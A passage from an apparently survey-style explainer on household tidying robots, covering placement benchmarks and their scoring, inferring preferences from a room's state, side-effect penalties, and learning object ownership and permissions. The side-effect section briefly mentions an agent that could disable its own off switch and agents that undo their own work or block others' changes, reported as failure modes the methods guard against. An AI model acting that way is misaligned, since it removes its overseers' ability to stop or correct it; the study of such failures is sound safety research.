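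To make a test case, the researchers take one of a person's six arrangements as the answer key and give the robot the other five as past arrangements. They then remove some or all of the objects from the key, and the robot has to put them back. Repeating this with different arrangements and different missing objects produced 110,000 cases, or about 255 for each arrangement a person made. Because the cases overlap heavily, the number of people is a better measure of the sample size. There were 72, about five per storage unit. The published scores come from 3,507 cases.

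The table shows placement accuracy on kinds of furniture that were not in the trained models' training data. The first three methods use a ready-made language model and were not trained on PARSEC.

| Method | What it sees | Identical shelves, stacked | Identical shelves, in a grid | Mixed furniture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five past arrangements and the current scene | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
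| APRICOT, asking no questions | Five past arrangements and the current scene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot variant | One past arrangement, picked at random | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | The current scene | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Collaborative filtering | Past arrangements | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

ContextSortLM did best on mixed furniture. This fits the earlier finding that people assign particular objects to particular surfaces when the surfaces differ, which gives a robot more to learn from. APRICOT fell furthest behind ContextSortLM on mixed furniture. Ramachandruni and Chernova think APRICOT's written summary of past arrangements was too general, so APRICOT crowded together things that the person had spread out. NeatNet scored 0.28 on units it had trained with.

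*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) gives the same averages for the first three methods, but it reuses the original predictions, so it does not independently confirm them. It adds a small model trained from scratch on one person's past arrangements, with no prior knowledge of what a mug or a towel is. This model also scored 0.59, and a hybrid that passes its uncertain cases to ContextSortLM scored 0.61. The small model can place an object sensibly only if that object appears in the person's past arrangements, so its score suggests that many of PARSEC's test objects do. TidyBot's 91.2% covers only new objects. PARSEC is therefore probably a weaker test of generalising to new objects than its low scores imply.

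The language-model predictions all came from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Neither paper reports PARSEC results for a newer model, so the scores can't show how well a robot sold in late 2026 would do.

### Acceptable answers that count as errors

Suppose a user has two identical shelves and five objects, three mugs and two bowls. The user wants the mugs together and the bowls together but doesn't mind which shelf each group is on. In the arrangement that serves as the answer key, the mugs happen to be on the left. Two robots fill the empty shelves:

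| | Left shelf | Right shelf | Placement accuracy | Objects to move to restore the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 3 mugs | 2 bowls | | |
| Robot A | 2 bowls | 3 mugs | 0% | 0 |
| Robot B | 2 mugs, 1 bowl | 1 mug, 1 bowl | 60% | 2 |

Robot A scores zero on placement accuracy and Robot B scores 60 points, even though the user would be happy with Robot A's shelves and would have to correct Robot B's.

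The last column shows a second measure that Ramachandruni and Chernova report, the number of incorrectly grouped objects. On empty or nearly empty shelves, all the models did better on this measure than on one that also required the right shelf. The two measures gave similar results once eight or more objects were in place, because few shelves were still free and choosing the group mostly meant choosing the shelf. If one mug had already been on the left, Robot A could have used it to choose the right shelf. Grouping can't replace placement accuracy, however, since a robot could keep all the medicines together on a shelf a toddler can reach and still get a perfect grouping score.

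Ramachandruni and Chernova also had 108 online raters judge the predictions. They picked 36 cases in which ContextSortLM, APRICOT, TidyBot and ConSOR had each produced a different arrangement, and assigned three raters to each case. Each rater studied the person's past arrangements, wrote a summary of them, marked any prediction that matched the person's preferences perfectly, and ranked all four predictions.

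| Judged a perfect match | Stacked shelves | Grid of shelves | Mixed furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| APRICOT, asking no questions | 45.2% | 43.2% | 7.1% |
| TidyBot variant | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| ConSOR | 26.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| None of the four | 16.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |

The samples are small. The percentages for mixed furniture correspond to 28 raters, of whom 17 approved of ContextSortLM's arrangement and two approved of APRICOT's. The rankings showed only two reliable differences: ContextSortLM ranked above TidyBot on stacked shelves and above APRICOT on mixed furniture. Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that people tolerate reasonable variations. But raters marked predictions down for putting unsuitable things in special-purpose places, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer.

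A rough calculation supports the idea that strict scoring is too harsh. If a robot places four objects and each has an independent 59% chance of matching the key, all four will match 0.59⁴ ≈ 12% of the time. Raters called ContextSortLM's whole arrangement a perfect match three to five times as often. However, errors tend to cluster, which would raise the 12%, and the raters were strangers, some of whom said they couldn't tell what the person wanted. The people who made the arrangements, whose judgment is the one that matters, never rated the predictions.

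### From 91% to 44%

TidyBot's score fell partly because PARSEC gave it only one past arrangement to learn from, picked at random. That arrangement may not include two objects for every place, as the examples in Wu and colleagues' benchmark always do, and it might come from a day when the person put the peanut butter somewhere unusual. APRICOT and ContextSortLM, which are given all five arrangements and the current scene, score nine and fifteen points higher, though they also differ from TidyBot in other ways.

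That still leaves a 32-point gap between ContextSortLM's 59% and TidyBot's 91.2%. Real users are less consistent than written rules, and PARSEC counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the place a person used on one occasion, even if they had used another the time before. The benchmarks also differ in their furniture and language models, so it's unknown how much each cause contributes to the gap.

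Abdo and colleagues measured how well a person could do with groceries. PARSEC has no such human score, and it doesn't measure how closely people would match their own arrangements if they arranged the same objects again. Without either figure, we can't tell how close 59% is to the best possible score.

### Answer keys with more than one right place

One remedy is to ask many people which places are acceptable. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) had 372 online workers sort the surfaces in a room by whether an object belongs there in a tidy home, turns up there in an untidy one, or would be implausible there. Ten workers judged each combination of object and room. Even after the researchers kept only the eight who agreed most, agreement was just fair to moderate for about 90% of the data, and it was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food.

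Housekeep offers graded scores as well as pass-or-fail ones. If seven of ten workers accept the cupboard for a tin of soup and four accept the counter, the graded scores are 0.7 and 0.4. With a pass mark of one half, the cupboard scores 1 and the counter 0. Another score uses how workers ranked the places. All of these measure how widely people accept a placement, so a robot could score well while ignoring what its own user wants.

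By contrast, when Hyk and Saisubramanian adapted Housekeep to test CLIPR, they counted only the most commonly accepted place as correct. Up to four of the other options for each object were places that Housekeep's workers had also accepted. Where there were four, a robot that chose at random among the acceptable places would score only 20%, even though at least one worker had accepted every place it chose. CLIPR's 47.8% looks better given such strict scoring.

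*RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 500 simulated household scenes. For each object, the benchmark lists the acceptable containers in order of priority, based on considerations such as material, purpose, safety and hygiene. Sharp tools, for instance, belong in a closed container. Any container on the list counts as correct, and a robot gets the same score for choosing the last as for choosing the first.

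With two examples per container, RoboTidy's own system placed 94.6% of objects correctly and TidyBot 85.7%. Without any examples, they scored 92.7% and 90.7%. The examples raised the first system's score by only two points and lowered TidyBot's by five, mostly because its accuracy in bedrooms dropped from 89.3% to 71.9%. Since a model can get nine in ten of RoboTidy's answers right without any information about the user, those answers must be close to common sense. A high score on RoboTidy is therefore very little evidence that a robot can learn a particular person's habits, though it is good evidence that the robot won't put things in silly places.

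In any such report, an evaluator should first look for the score without examples. On TidyBot's benchmark, the examples raised the score by about 46 points, so the benchmark does test personal preferences, even if those preferences are artificially neat.

Sun and colleagues also tested a physical robot on a workbench with 12 objects and three containers. It correctly put away four to eight objects, depending on its training and instructions.

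### Rules, simulated users and real people

Rules written by a designer are useful for testing whether a robot can find a preference in a few examples and apply it. The designer knows the right answer, can vary one thing at a time, and can rerun the test after every software change. A robot that fails is unlikely to cope with a real household, but the test doesn't measure how many households follow rules of that kind.

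Simulating users with language models is a cheap way to test a wider variety of people. Collin and Ayub had a model act out ten styles of organising, including a person who crams every surface and one who keeps everything within low reach, but they warn that the results are not validated human data. Such tests can compare methods on unusual users whom a small survey would miss. However, simulated habits can all be believable without matching the mix found in real homes. *User-Centric Object Navigation* (2026) generated household habits artificially, such as leaving the coffee jar by the kettle, and had 26 people check them. They judged 98.5% of the habits feasible and 96.7% of the object placements consistent with the habits. The paper presents this only as a check on plausibility.

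*When to Personalize Household Object Search* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that personalisation made predictions more accurate in simulation, but real people mostly preferred the predictions made without it. Two hundred people reported where they keep 15 easily mislaid objects and filled in a short personality questionnaire. The researchers tuned a language model on the answers, had it simulate how people with different personalities move things around over 14 days, and trained a predictor on the simulated moves. In the simulation, this personalised predictor named the right room 66.4% of the time, against 57.6% for a baseline that ignored personality. The 200 people rated the simulated moves as fairly plausible, 3.85 out of 5. They then compared the two predictors' answers without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they chose the personalised answer 28.4% of the time for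 objects with a fixed place, such as toothbrushes, and 36.3% for objects that often get moved, such as phones.

Li and colleagues stress the rise from 28.4% to 36.3% and recommend personalising mainly for objects that often get moved. The predictor also picked the room participants said was right 61.1% of the time. Li and colleagues give no baseline score for that test, and the simulator had already been tuned on the same people's answers, so the figure is weak evidence on whether personality helps.

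Simulated users are also a problem when the robot has to talk to them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and software agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made retail agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately hard ones. Neither study involved tidying, but a robot that learns by asking questions faces the same problem, because real people give vague answers or lose patience.

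Of these sources, only arrangements by real people, as in PARSEC, can show how varied and inconsistent preferences are. However, PARSEC's workers were organising on-screen units they had never used. Fashae and colleagues asked participants whether they had placed things according to their everyday routine, but the kitchen was a picture, so no participant had a routine there. A person's own kitchen also reflects years of small adjustments.

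### Tests in people's own homes

Few studies have examined how people arrange real cupboards. In *Robots in the Home*, Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015) studied how people organise their kitchens, released a dataset of real kitchens, and outlined how a robot might use it to return objects to their places.

In *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) tested predictions against where people actually keep things. Participants supplied pictures of 74 kitchens and marked where they stored bottle openers, plastic containers, painkillers and screwdrivers. Some also added an item of their choice, giving 100 test cases in total. Each picture showed about 19 drawers, cabinets and other containers, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. People who guessed from the pictures were right about 30% of the time. The researchers' system, which describes the containers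 in words and asks a language model to choose, did slightly worse.

In a stranger's kitchen, a first guess based on common sense is wrong about seven times out of ten, even when a person makes it. Personal information could improve on that a lot, but the study can't show how much because it gave neither the people nor the models any examples of the household's habits.

Researchers could fill this gap without a robot by asking people where they keep thirty things at home, giving the model ten of the answers, and having it predict the other twenty. The residents would then mark each wrong prediction as acceptable or not, a judgment PARSEC could not collect for its workers' shelves. A month later they would answer the same questions again, to show how consistent their own answers are. Even a good result would need checking with a robot in a real household, because Patel and Chernova (2026) found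 in *Robots That Take Initiative* that tests against a fixed record overstate how well a robot does once its user starts reacting to it.

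## Deciding which objects to leave where they are

A robot that predicts a place for every object it is given has no separate option to leave an object alone. It will leave a jigsaw on the coffee table only if the table is one of the surfaces it can choose and it predicts that the table is the most likely place for a jigsaw. Otherwise, it will move the jigsaw, perhaps to the shelf where the family keeps its puzzles.

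Most things in a lived-in room are already where people want them, so a robot that reconsiders every object can misplace as many as it fixes, even if it is usually right. Suppose a room holds 100 objects, ten of them out of place, and the robot picks the right place for any object 90% of the time. It corrects nine of the ten, but it also moves nine of the other 90 to the wrong place. The room still has ten misplaced objects, and people now have to look for nine that were in the right place before.

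A robot has to decide whether to move an object before it decides where the object goes. Kant and colleagues built this step into Housekeep, in which a robot explores an untidy virtual house without instructions and must first pick out the misplaced objects (in their example, a lunch bag and a Lego set). But a Lego set on the floor isn't misplaced if someone is still building it, and the robot can't tell whether they are from general knowledge of where Lego belongs.

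### Judging by appearance

Some of the evidence that an object should be left alone is visible. *MessyNav* (Llontop, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that clears a path through clutter. A vision-language model labels each object in the way as movable or not before the robot plans any movement. The model assesses whether the robot could physically move the object, then whether it should, given how fragile and valuable the object looks and whether its arrangement seems intentional. It treats things that function together as one unit, so the robot can move an empty cart but not one carrying glassware. Loose toy blocks may be pushable, but not once a child has built something with them, and the jigsaw is a similar case.

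On 217 objects in 100 photographs, the labels matched an expert's 85.7% of the time. A simpler method that gave all objects of the same kind one label, such as marking every cart movable, matched 66.4%. Since 123 of the objects should have stayed put, a robot that moved nothing would have scored 56.7%. On a physical robot, 10 of 15 runs reached the goal without an unsafe move, compared with 6 of 15 when the model planned straight from the image. The sample is small, but it supports having the robot decide in a separate step whether to move an object. The labels mostly concern damage, so they could miss a shirt that its owner has laid over a chair for tomorrow, which isn't fragile or valuable and doesn't look carefully arranged.

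A robot may also have to go and look more closely. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) presents a dataset of 308 objects on 70 real cluttered surfaces. Five annotators chose the most appropriate way to tidy each object. In one case, the robot must work out what a toy sports car is built from before deciding what to do with it. In the overview photographs, 68% of the items were partly or wholly hidden by other objects, so the dataset adds five close-ups. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a single demonstration in which a robot followed a set of cleaning rules at an unoccupied desk. It took away an empty juice bottle and left a laptop and the power bank connected to it, though the power cable was a helpful clue.

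### What the present state of a home shows

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot can also infer what people want from the state of their home, because they have been acting on their preferences there since long before the robot arrived. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot sees that the vase is intact. Someone who didn't care about vases would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that Alice presumably does care, and goes around it.

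Formally, the robot tries to infer θ, a list of weights that says how much Alice likes or dislikes features of the home, such as the number of broken vases. It sees only the present state, s₀, so it considers every history that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over all histories ending in s₀, of the probability of that history if Alice's preferences were θ.

It then looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely, taking into account how plausible those preferences were to begin with. The calculation assumes that Alice acts almost at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better than the rest.

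Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she were indifferent to the vase, she would have a 30% chance of breaking it on each crossing, so it would survive all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%. If she cares about it, its chance of surviving might be 95%. A robot that initially thought the two equally likely and finds the vase intact should now be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.03) ≈ 97% sure that she cares. It learns nothing about the carpet, because in this example the carpet looks the same whether or not people walk on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) changes the example so that walking leaves marks on the carpet. If the carpet is still pristine, people must have avoided it, and the robot should too.

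The half-finished jigsaw is strong evidence of this kind. Someone fitted several hundred pieces together, and the people who use that table have been working around them. The shirt on the chair is much weaker evidence, because it would be there whether its owner had laid it out or just dropped it. The inference therefore protects things that took effort to make or preserve. It does little for things that people put down without thinking, which are much of what a tidying robot deals with.

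The premise also fails for the mess itself, since the robot is there precisely because part of the room is not as people want it. Shah and colleagues handle the assigned task by adding it to the inferred preferences:

θ(final) = θ(Alice) + λ · θ(task),

where λ sets how much weight the task gets. They acknowledge that the two will usually conflict, because the first favours keeping things as they are and the second favours some change. One remedy they suggest is to separate Alice's own errands from the conditions she respects during all of them, such as not breaking vases. Another is for the robot to tell Alice about the conflict and ask.

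What the robot learns also depends on how long it assumes people have been acting in the home. When Shah and colleagues had it assume too long a history, it still tended to learn correctly what not to do, since a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence that someone cares about it. But it got worse at learning what to do, because if Alice had put only two apples in a basket in all that time, the robot would infer that she doesn't want apples very much.

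The method can fail when people never had an opportunity to do harm. In one test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken but directly in the robot's way. The intact vase was therefore no evidence of her preferences, so the robot gave broken vases almost no weight and walked into it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the routes she might have taken passed it. Homes contain many objects like this. If nobody has reached for the box on top of the wardrobe in years, its position is poor evidence about whether the robot may move it.

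All of these tests took place in small grid worlds, with hand-written features and a robot that had an exact model of how its surroundings worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxes these assumptions by training a model to simulate backwards from the observed state. The method worked fairly well on simulated physical tasks, but the paper concludes that the state of the world can't completely replace more direct information about what people want.

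### Penalising change in general

Another approach makes no attempt to learn what people want. The designer subtracts a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task, so that the robot changes no more than it needs to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(present state; baseline state),

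where d measures how far the robot has taken the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. A robot crossing a room goes around the vase because the detour costs little. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, depends on how hard it is to get to each possible state of the world. If the robot needs N steps to reach a state, its reachability is γᴺ, with γ usually just below 1. The penalty d is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. Take just one of those states, the living room as it was, and let γ be 0.99:

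- The robot has carried the mug to the kitchen and could bring it back in 20 steps. Reachability has fallen from 1 to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, a loss of 0.18.
- The robot has broken up the jigsaw and would need 1,000 steps to redo it. Reachability has fallen almost to zero, a loss of nearly 1.

If γ is exactly 1, the measure counts only changes the robot can never undo, so a robot that could put a jigsaw puzzle back together could break it up without penalty.

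Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related method called attainable utility preservation. They give the robot a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the robot could still expect on goal i after taking action a in state s. Dividing the penalty by the total the robot could achieve after doing nothing keeps the scale of the goals from mattering. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in tests, probably because breaking something interferes with many goals at once. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise a robot could disable its own off switch without penalty, since staying on lets it achieve more.

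Both methods need a baseline, and the obvious choices cause trouble:

| Baseline | The robot compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when it began | It stops other people's changes. In one test, it took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. |
| Inaction | the world if it had never acted | It undoes its own work. In another test, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be broken. |
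| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped its latest action | It misses delayed effects unless it also predicts what would follow. |

In a home, the first baseline would give the robot a reason to prevent or undo changes the family made as they went on using the room. With the second, the robot might put the shirt away, collect its reward, and then drop the shirt back over the chair. Stepwise inaction avoids both problems because it penalizes the robot for each action only once, when the robot takes it. With this baseline, attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, and both measures did well in the three main tests that Krakovna and colleagues ran.

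Even a well-designed penalty discourages tidying, because tidying consists of changing things. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each object it puts away and, for simplicity, the penalty counts only the loss of the original room. Putting the mug away is worthwhile if 0.18β is less than 1, and boxing the jigsaw isn't worthwhile if β is more than 1. With any β between 1 and about 5.5, the robot therefore correctly puts the mug away and leaves the jigsaw out. But no β makes it put the shirt away if its owner dropped it on the chair and leave it there if its owner laid it out for the morning. Putting the shirt in a drawer is equally easy to undo in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

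One of Shah and colleagues' tests shows the same conflict. A toy train was running and one of its two spare batteries was gone, which suggested that Alice wanted the train to keep running. A robot with a relative-reachability penalty treated using up the last battery as a side effect, and let the train stop unless its task explicitly rewarded a working train. A robot penalised for any departure from the starting state did the same. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences from the room put in the last battery. A penalty is still a reasonable way to discourage drastic actions, but a tidying robot also needs to learn which changes its user wants.

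### An option to leave things out

Collin and Ayub add "unplaced" to the list of surfaces, so that the robot can choose to leave an object out just as it can choose a drawer. Their system, APOLLO, combines the small model trained on one person's past arrangements with a language model that follows ContextSortLM's method. The small model represents each object x and each surface s by lists of 32 numbers and scores every pair:

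score(x, s) = E(x) · v(s) + b(s).

E(x) is the object's list. The surface's list, v(s), is the sum of the surface's own numbers, the average of the lists for the objects already on it, and a weighted summary of the whole room. A mug therefore scores well with a shelf of cups if this person has kept such things together before. The term b(s) raises or lowers a surface's score by the same amount for every object. "Unplaced" has its own numbers and its own b(s), just as a shelf does. To train the model, the software repeatedly removes up to six objects from a past arrangement and adjusts all these numbers until the model puts the objects back correctly. The model turns the scores into probabilities.

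APOLLO passes an object to the language model if the small model's two highest probabilities are close, with the threshold set at a gap of 0.05 in the main test. If the probabilities are 0.31 for the drawer and 0.28 for "unplaced", the gap is 0.03 and the language model decides. If they are 0.60 and 0.15, APOLLO keeps the small model's answer. The gap doesn't take into account how bad each mistake would be, as a threshold based on the harm from mistakes would. Collin and Ayub chose 0.05 by trying different values on stored predictions, which would make the result look better than it should if those predictions came from the test itself.

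They tested APOLLO on APOR, the dataset in which a language model simulated three users for each of ten organising styles. Each user arranged up to 20 objects in each of five rooms, six times, for a total of 900 arrangements. About half of the objects suited the room, and the rest came from the full catalogue of 581, which gave users a reason to leave some out. The researchers then deleted 60% of the left-out objects at random to lower the proportion left out, so their choice partly determines how often a robot should abstain in APOR.

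| Method | Share left, of objects to leave | Share placed correctly, of objects to place | Share correct, of all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Small model alone | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Leaving everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | about 0.30 |

The last row is a calculation, not a test result. Across the ten styles, an average of about 30% of the objects the robot had to decide about belonged in "unplaced", so a robot that never moved anything would get roughly that share right. It would beat the language model overall and come within nine points of APOLLO. For five of the ten styles, the language model did worse than a robot that left everything where it was. The model was Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

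### Whether the small model knows what to leave

The small model's score of 0.56 doesn't by itself show that it can recognise which objects to leave, because a robot that left 56% of objects at random would get the same score. We would also need to know how often the small model leaves objects it should have placed, which Collin and Ayub don't report. It placed 17% of those objects correctly, but the published scores don't show how many of the other 83% it left and how many it put in the wrong place.

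The small model may lean towards leaving objects where they are. Five past arrangements contain at most 100 objects, out of a catalogue of 581, so the model has probably never seen many of the objects in a new scene. Because it starts with no general knowledge, its numbers for an unfamiliar object are uninformative, and the fixed bonuses can determine its choice. "Unplaced" probably has a large bonus for most users, because the objects they put away are spread over many surfaces, while everything they leave out counts towards a single option.

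For all ten styles, however, the small model did better than leaving everything where it was. The clearest case is "Cluttercore" users, who want nearly everything on display and leave out only 3%. The model got 26% right for them, and nearly all of that must have come from placing things. For "Exclusionist" users, who leave out 72%, it got 77% right. Its lead was between four and twelve points in the nine styles other than Cluttercore. The most likely explanation is that the model learns roughly how much each person leaves out, but less about which things.

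The language model's help makes little difference overall. Compared with the small model alone, APOLLO scores eight points higher on objects to place and nine points lower on objects to leave, which raises its overall score by one point. APOLLO passes an object to the language model when the small model's two best options are within 0.05 of each other, which happened for 57% of objects on APOR and 23% on PARSEC. In the most complex third of rooms, APOLLO left only 38% of the objects it should have left, and its overall score was slightly lower than the small model's (0.33 against 0.34).

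Leaving an object out in APOR also differs from leaving a jigsaw on its table. Every object the robot has to decide about is off the furniture at the start, and "unplaced" means that the object is irrelevant to how the user wants the room arranged, as a garden trowel might be in a bathroom. It doesn't mean that the object is fine where it is, or that the robot is forbidden to touch it, which may depend on who owns it. The robot never decides about objects already on a surface. Collin and Ayub put some of those in the wrong place, but only to test whether this made predictions for the other objects worse, and no method's score fell by more than 1.4 points. No one has checked that real people leave out the same things as these synthetic users.

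### Leaving things alone in a whole room

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests robots in a simulated copy of a real home, varied to make 50 layouts. One of its four open-ended jobs is tidying a room where belongings and rubbish are scattered about and other things are already in the right place. The robot receives written notes on where the household keeps its belongings and how it sorts waste, but no list of what to move. It has to put misplaced things away, clear the rubbish and clean any stains off the table without disturbing correctly placed objects.

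The score is the percentage of available credit, with partial credit for unfinished work. Two models that turn camera images directly into movements scored 0.7% and 1.6% on tidying. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs to control the robot, did better. Codex with GPT-6 Astra scored 17.4%, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.5%, and Antigravity with Gemini 4 Argon scored 6.0%. Codex achieved the best result, 20.7%, after ten rounds of improving its own control programs.

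Much of this was clumsiness. Mao and colleagues found that 82% of the coding agents' problems in carrying out actions were movements that the robot couldn't make or that fell short. The robots may therefore have left many things alone because they couldn't move them. Robots can lose credit for disturbing a completed placement, but the scores don't separate these losses from unfinished jobs, and the researchers don't report how often robots disturbed things that were already in place.

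Another of their tests measures more directly whether a robot can tell which objects need attention. The robot only has to touch those objects, and if there are N of them, it may touch at most N + 2 different things, so it can't succeed by touching everything. The best system found 37% of the targets across settings that included tidying. That figure is hard to interpret without a chance rate. For example, in a room with 20 objects, six of them targets, a robot that touched eight at random would find 40% of the targets on average, though it would first have to find its way to the objects. On a matched set of trials, Codex found 38% of the targets in simulation and 33% with a physical robot.

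An evaluator could measure disturbance directly by starting the robot in a room that its residents already consider tidy. Anything the robot moved and didn't put back would be a mistake.

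## Finding out whose things they are and what may not be touched

The mug on the coffee table could belong to either adult, and one of them doesn't want the robot touching their things. To tell whether it may put the mug away, the robot has to keep four facts apart, because knowing one of them doesn't settle the others:

| What the robot must know | How it can differ from the rest |
|---|---|
| Who owns the object | A father's laptop is still his while his son does homework on it. |
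| Who uses it | The whole family may drink from a mug that one adult owns. |
| Who may permit its handling | The child owns the drawing, but a parent may have the last word on whether the robot moves it. |
| Where the robot may not go, and what it may not look at | Someone may let the robot carry their post but not read it. |

Researchers built three of the four ownership systems described below so that a robot could carry out requests such as "bring me my cup". For these requests, knowing who owns an object is enough. A tidying robot mostly handles things nobody has asked it to fetch, so it also needs the other three facts.

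### Learning from being told to stop

Suppose a robot picks up a mug to take it to the sink, and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, point out that the robot has just learned three things: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot shouldn't pick it up, and the reason is that it is Casey's. Their system stores each kind of information separately:

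- *Ownership* is a probability for each pair of person and object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than one, because people can own things together.
- *Permissions* cover particular objects. The robot might be free to handle everything of Blake's except a favourite pencil.
- *Norms* are general rules with conditions, such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns".

The robot checks its norms and permissions before it acts. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the norm against throwing away owned things applies with a strength of 0.75, and the robot won't throw the wallet away if that strength exceeds a threshold set by the user. The robot is allowed to do anything its norms and permissions don't forbid, so one that has learned nothing yet is allowed to handle everything.

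The program learns norms from corrections. When a user says "no" and no existing norm explains why, the program starts with a rule that has no conditions, such as "never do this to anything", and adds conditions until the rule covers the new case and as few permitted cases as possible. When a user says "yes" and this contradicts a norm, the program adds an exception. Users can also state a norm directly, and the program narrows it if it conflicts with earlier examples. For example, someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it.

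The robot can also reason backwards from a prohibition to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

P(Casey owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Casey owns it) × P(Casey owns it) / P(forbidden).

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a mug is Casey's, nobody else could own it, and the robot's only norm forbids throwing away owned things. The chance that throwing the mug away is forbidden is then also 0.3. If someone forbids it, the formula gives 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the mug must be Casey's. But if the mug is red and a second norm forbids throwing away red things, the robot already knew that throwing it away was forbidden. The formula then gives 1 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, so the robot learns nothing about the owner.

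A surprising "no" can mean either that the object has an owner the robot didn't know about or that the robot's norms are incomplete. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to decide between the two. Their program looks for new norms only if the existing ones contradict more than 10% of the permissions people have given it.

They tested the system on 20 simulated blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn not to throw away anyone's blocks, not to pick up the second person's, and not to collect red ones. After being told what it could do with half the blocks, it predicted 94.5% of permissions correctly if it knew the owners for certain, and 84.2% if it was only 40% to 80% sure of them. Assuming everything was allowed would have been correct for 58.3%.

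When the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, learning what was allowed as it worked, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. On the collecting task, the averages were 6.3 and 8.75. A mistake meant either attempting something forbidden or failing to do something permitted, and the simulation corrected each one immediately. In a home, somebody would have to watch the robot and correct it before it threw away something it shouldn't.

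In a demonstration on a physical Baxter robot, a user stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying "that's mine", and it then left the user's other red objects alone. When a second user told the robot to throw away an object it believed belonged to the first user, it refused. The second user then claimed to be the sole owner, and the robot threw the object away. A child could get rid of a sibling's toy by making the same claim.

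### Asking before touching anything

Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects*, present ActOwL, which has the robot ask about ownership beforehand so that it doesn't have to reach for the wrong thing and be corrected. A language model first sorts the kinds of object in the home into shared and owned, and the robot asks only about the owned ones. It starts with the question that has the highest information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Each answer updates a statistical model based on the assumption that one person's things tend to lie close together and look alike, so learning who owns a red backpack also helps the robot guess who owns a red book beside it. The software gives the speaker's name to the language model that interprets the answers, so that "mine" can be matched to a person.

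In a simulated home with 12 objects, ActOwL learned who owned what with fewer questions than the alternatives. However, the researchers had given each person's things a consistent colour, which few real households would have. With 20 objects, some in inconsistent colours, ActOwL did worse than a version that skipped the initial sorting. The language model had classed boxes as shared although they had owners, so the robot never asked about them. This mistake is dangerous in a tidying robot because it would treat somebody's private box as common property.

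### How COIN lists the possible owners

Several of the same researchers went on to build COIN, which doesn't rule out any questions in advance. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, describe a simulated household of Bob, an office worker, Mary, a homemaker, and their son Tom, who is at elementary school. For each object, COIN works as follows:

1. The software gathers the evidence. This includes each person's role and occupation, a summary of who has used the object and when, and the five nearest and five most similar-looking objects, along with their owners where known. The summary for a marker pen might show that Bob used it four times and put it back once, most recently within the past day, while Mary used it once, 12 days ago.
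2. A language model gives each person a score from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to own the object. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because an object can have several owners.
3. Conformal prediction turns the scores into a list of possible owners.
4. The robot asks about the object it is least certain of, naming one or two likely owners and offering "someone else" as a further option.
5. The software records the answer as fact and has the language model score the remaining objects again, with the answer as new evidence.

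COIN needs the third step because a language model's score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the person owns the object 70% of the time. Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains a true one at a chosen rate. It uses calibration objects, whose owners the robot already knows, to measure how far off the scores tend to be. Each calibration object gets an error score:

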